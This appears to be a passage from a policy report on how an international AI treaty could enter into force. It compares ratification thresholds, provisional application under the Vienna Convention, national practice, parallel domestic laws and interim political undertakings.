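When a treaty enters into force depends on how many ratifications it needs. Suppose the specimen agreement opens for signature on 1 March 2027, and China, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, India, Canada, Brazil and Russia each take as long to ratify it as they did before. For simplicity, we also assume it enters into force on the day of the last ratification it needs.

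| Rule | At the chemical treaty's pace | At the Paris Agreement's pace |
|---|---|---|
| Any five of the eight | October 2030 (1,328 days) | September 2027 (195 days) |
| All eight | December 2031 (1,757 days) | August 2030 (1,263 days) |

Five of these states had ratified the chemical treaty once India did so on 3 September 1996, and the Paris Agreement once South Korea did so on 3 November 2016. Russia was last both times. At the Paris pace, the other seven would finish by late September 2027, so a rule requiring all eight to ratify would make them wait almost three years for Russia.

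Even this understates the problem, because a state whose ratification is required can use it as leverage. All eight are among the 44 states that must ratify the test ban treaty before it enters into force. Brazil ratified in 1998, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor, and the United Kingdom, Japan, Canada and South Korea had also ratified by September 1999. The treaty would have been in force for 27 years under a five-of-eight rule, but it has never entered into force. India has not signed it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

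A low threshold might also lead governments to delay ratifying, for fear of being among the first. If the five states were Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Brazil, their developers would have to report training runs while their Chinese competitors did not.

The Paris formula is a possible compromise, since it made entry into force depend on large emitters without naming any. An AI treaty could similarly take effect only once states hosting a certain share of the world's AI computing power had joined. That share would need to be set carefully, because at 55 per cent, any country with more than 45 per cent of the total could block the treaty alone, and the United States almost certainly has that much.

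### Applying a treaty provisionally

Article 25 of the Vienna Convention lets governments apply all or part of a treaty provisionally before it enters into force, if the treaty allows it or they agree to do so in some other way.

*The Provisional Application of Treaties* (Gómez-Robledo, 2018) points out that the legal effects of provisional application were unclear for a long time. According to the *Guide to Provisional Application of Treaties* (2021) by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, unless the states agree otherwise, provisional application is legally binding, and a state is responsible for any breach and cannot use its domestic law as an excuse. Russia had applied an energy treaty provisionally but never ratified it when arbitrators ordered it in 2014 to pay about $50 billion under that treaty to shareholders of the oil company Yukos, which it has not done.

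A state can end its provisional application of a treaty more easily than it can withdraw from a treaty in force. Unless the treaty provides otherwise, the state need only notify the other states that it does not intend to become a party.

Provisional application can work for inspections. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention on 14 September 2013, under threat of military strikes, and promised to apply it provisionally for the 30 days before it took effect there. The first inspectors reached Damascus on 1 October. But they were there to inspect the government's own military sites. Most of these countries would still need a statute before inspectors could enter a private data centre.

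Domestic rules on provisional application vary a lot:

- Russia uses it readily. It told the United Nations in 2014 that it was applying more than 120 treaties this way, mostly on trade, energy and customs. If a treaty needs a federal law, the government must send it to the Duma within six months, though missing that deadline does not end the international obligation.
- Canada waits until any necessary legislation is in force, as its statement in the United Nations' *Information concerning the practice of States in relation to the provisional application* explains.
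- India told the United Nations that the practice goes against its dualist system.
- Brazil does not use it at all. Galindo (2021), in *Report of the International Law Commission (Cluster I)*, explains that Congress objected to Article 25 when it approved the Vienna Convention, so Brazil ratified with a reservation.

In Russia, a provisionally applied treaty can affect individuals. Customs officers charged a man named Ushakov higher duties under one that the government had not officially published. In 2012 the Constitutional Court upheld provisional application but ordered the legislature to make rules for publishing these treaties.

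Drafters can accommodate these differences by making provisional application optional. Under the 2013 Arms Trade Treaty, for example, a state could declare on signing that it would immediately apply two articles on arms exports. Export licensing would be the part of the specimen agreement best suited to such a clause, because it rarely needs a parliamentary vote.

### Parallel laws and interim promises

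Governments can also agree on common rules and pass them at home without a treaty. Each law then binds developers as soon as it takes effect, but governments have no legal duty to one another to pass or keep these laws, so any parliament can repeal its own without breaking a treaty.

The global minimum tax began this way in October 2021, when more than 130 governments endorsed a non-binding plan to tax large multinational companies at 15 per cent or more. The EU, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea and Canada all had rules that started to apply during 2024. That was faster than any of the eight states ratified the chemical treaty, even though the tax required detailed legislation. But if one country did not collect the tax, others could, so staying out saved a company little and cost the government revenue. AI rules would lack this advantage, because no country can collect another's missing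 incident reports. Refusing to export chips to countries without equivalent laws would come closer to creating the same incentive.

The quickest option is a non-binding interim text in which governments promise to act as though the treaty already applied. Australia generally avoids provisional application, but it told the UN that it may exchange such a political undertaking with a treaty partner while its parliament examines the treaty. Brazil and India could do the same without contradicting their position on Article 25. The text would not bind governments or developers, but officials could start within weeks to exchange incident reports that their governments already receive, as far as their secrecy and data protection laws allowed.
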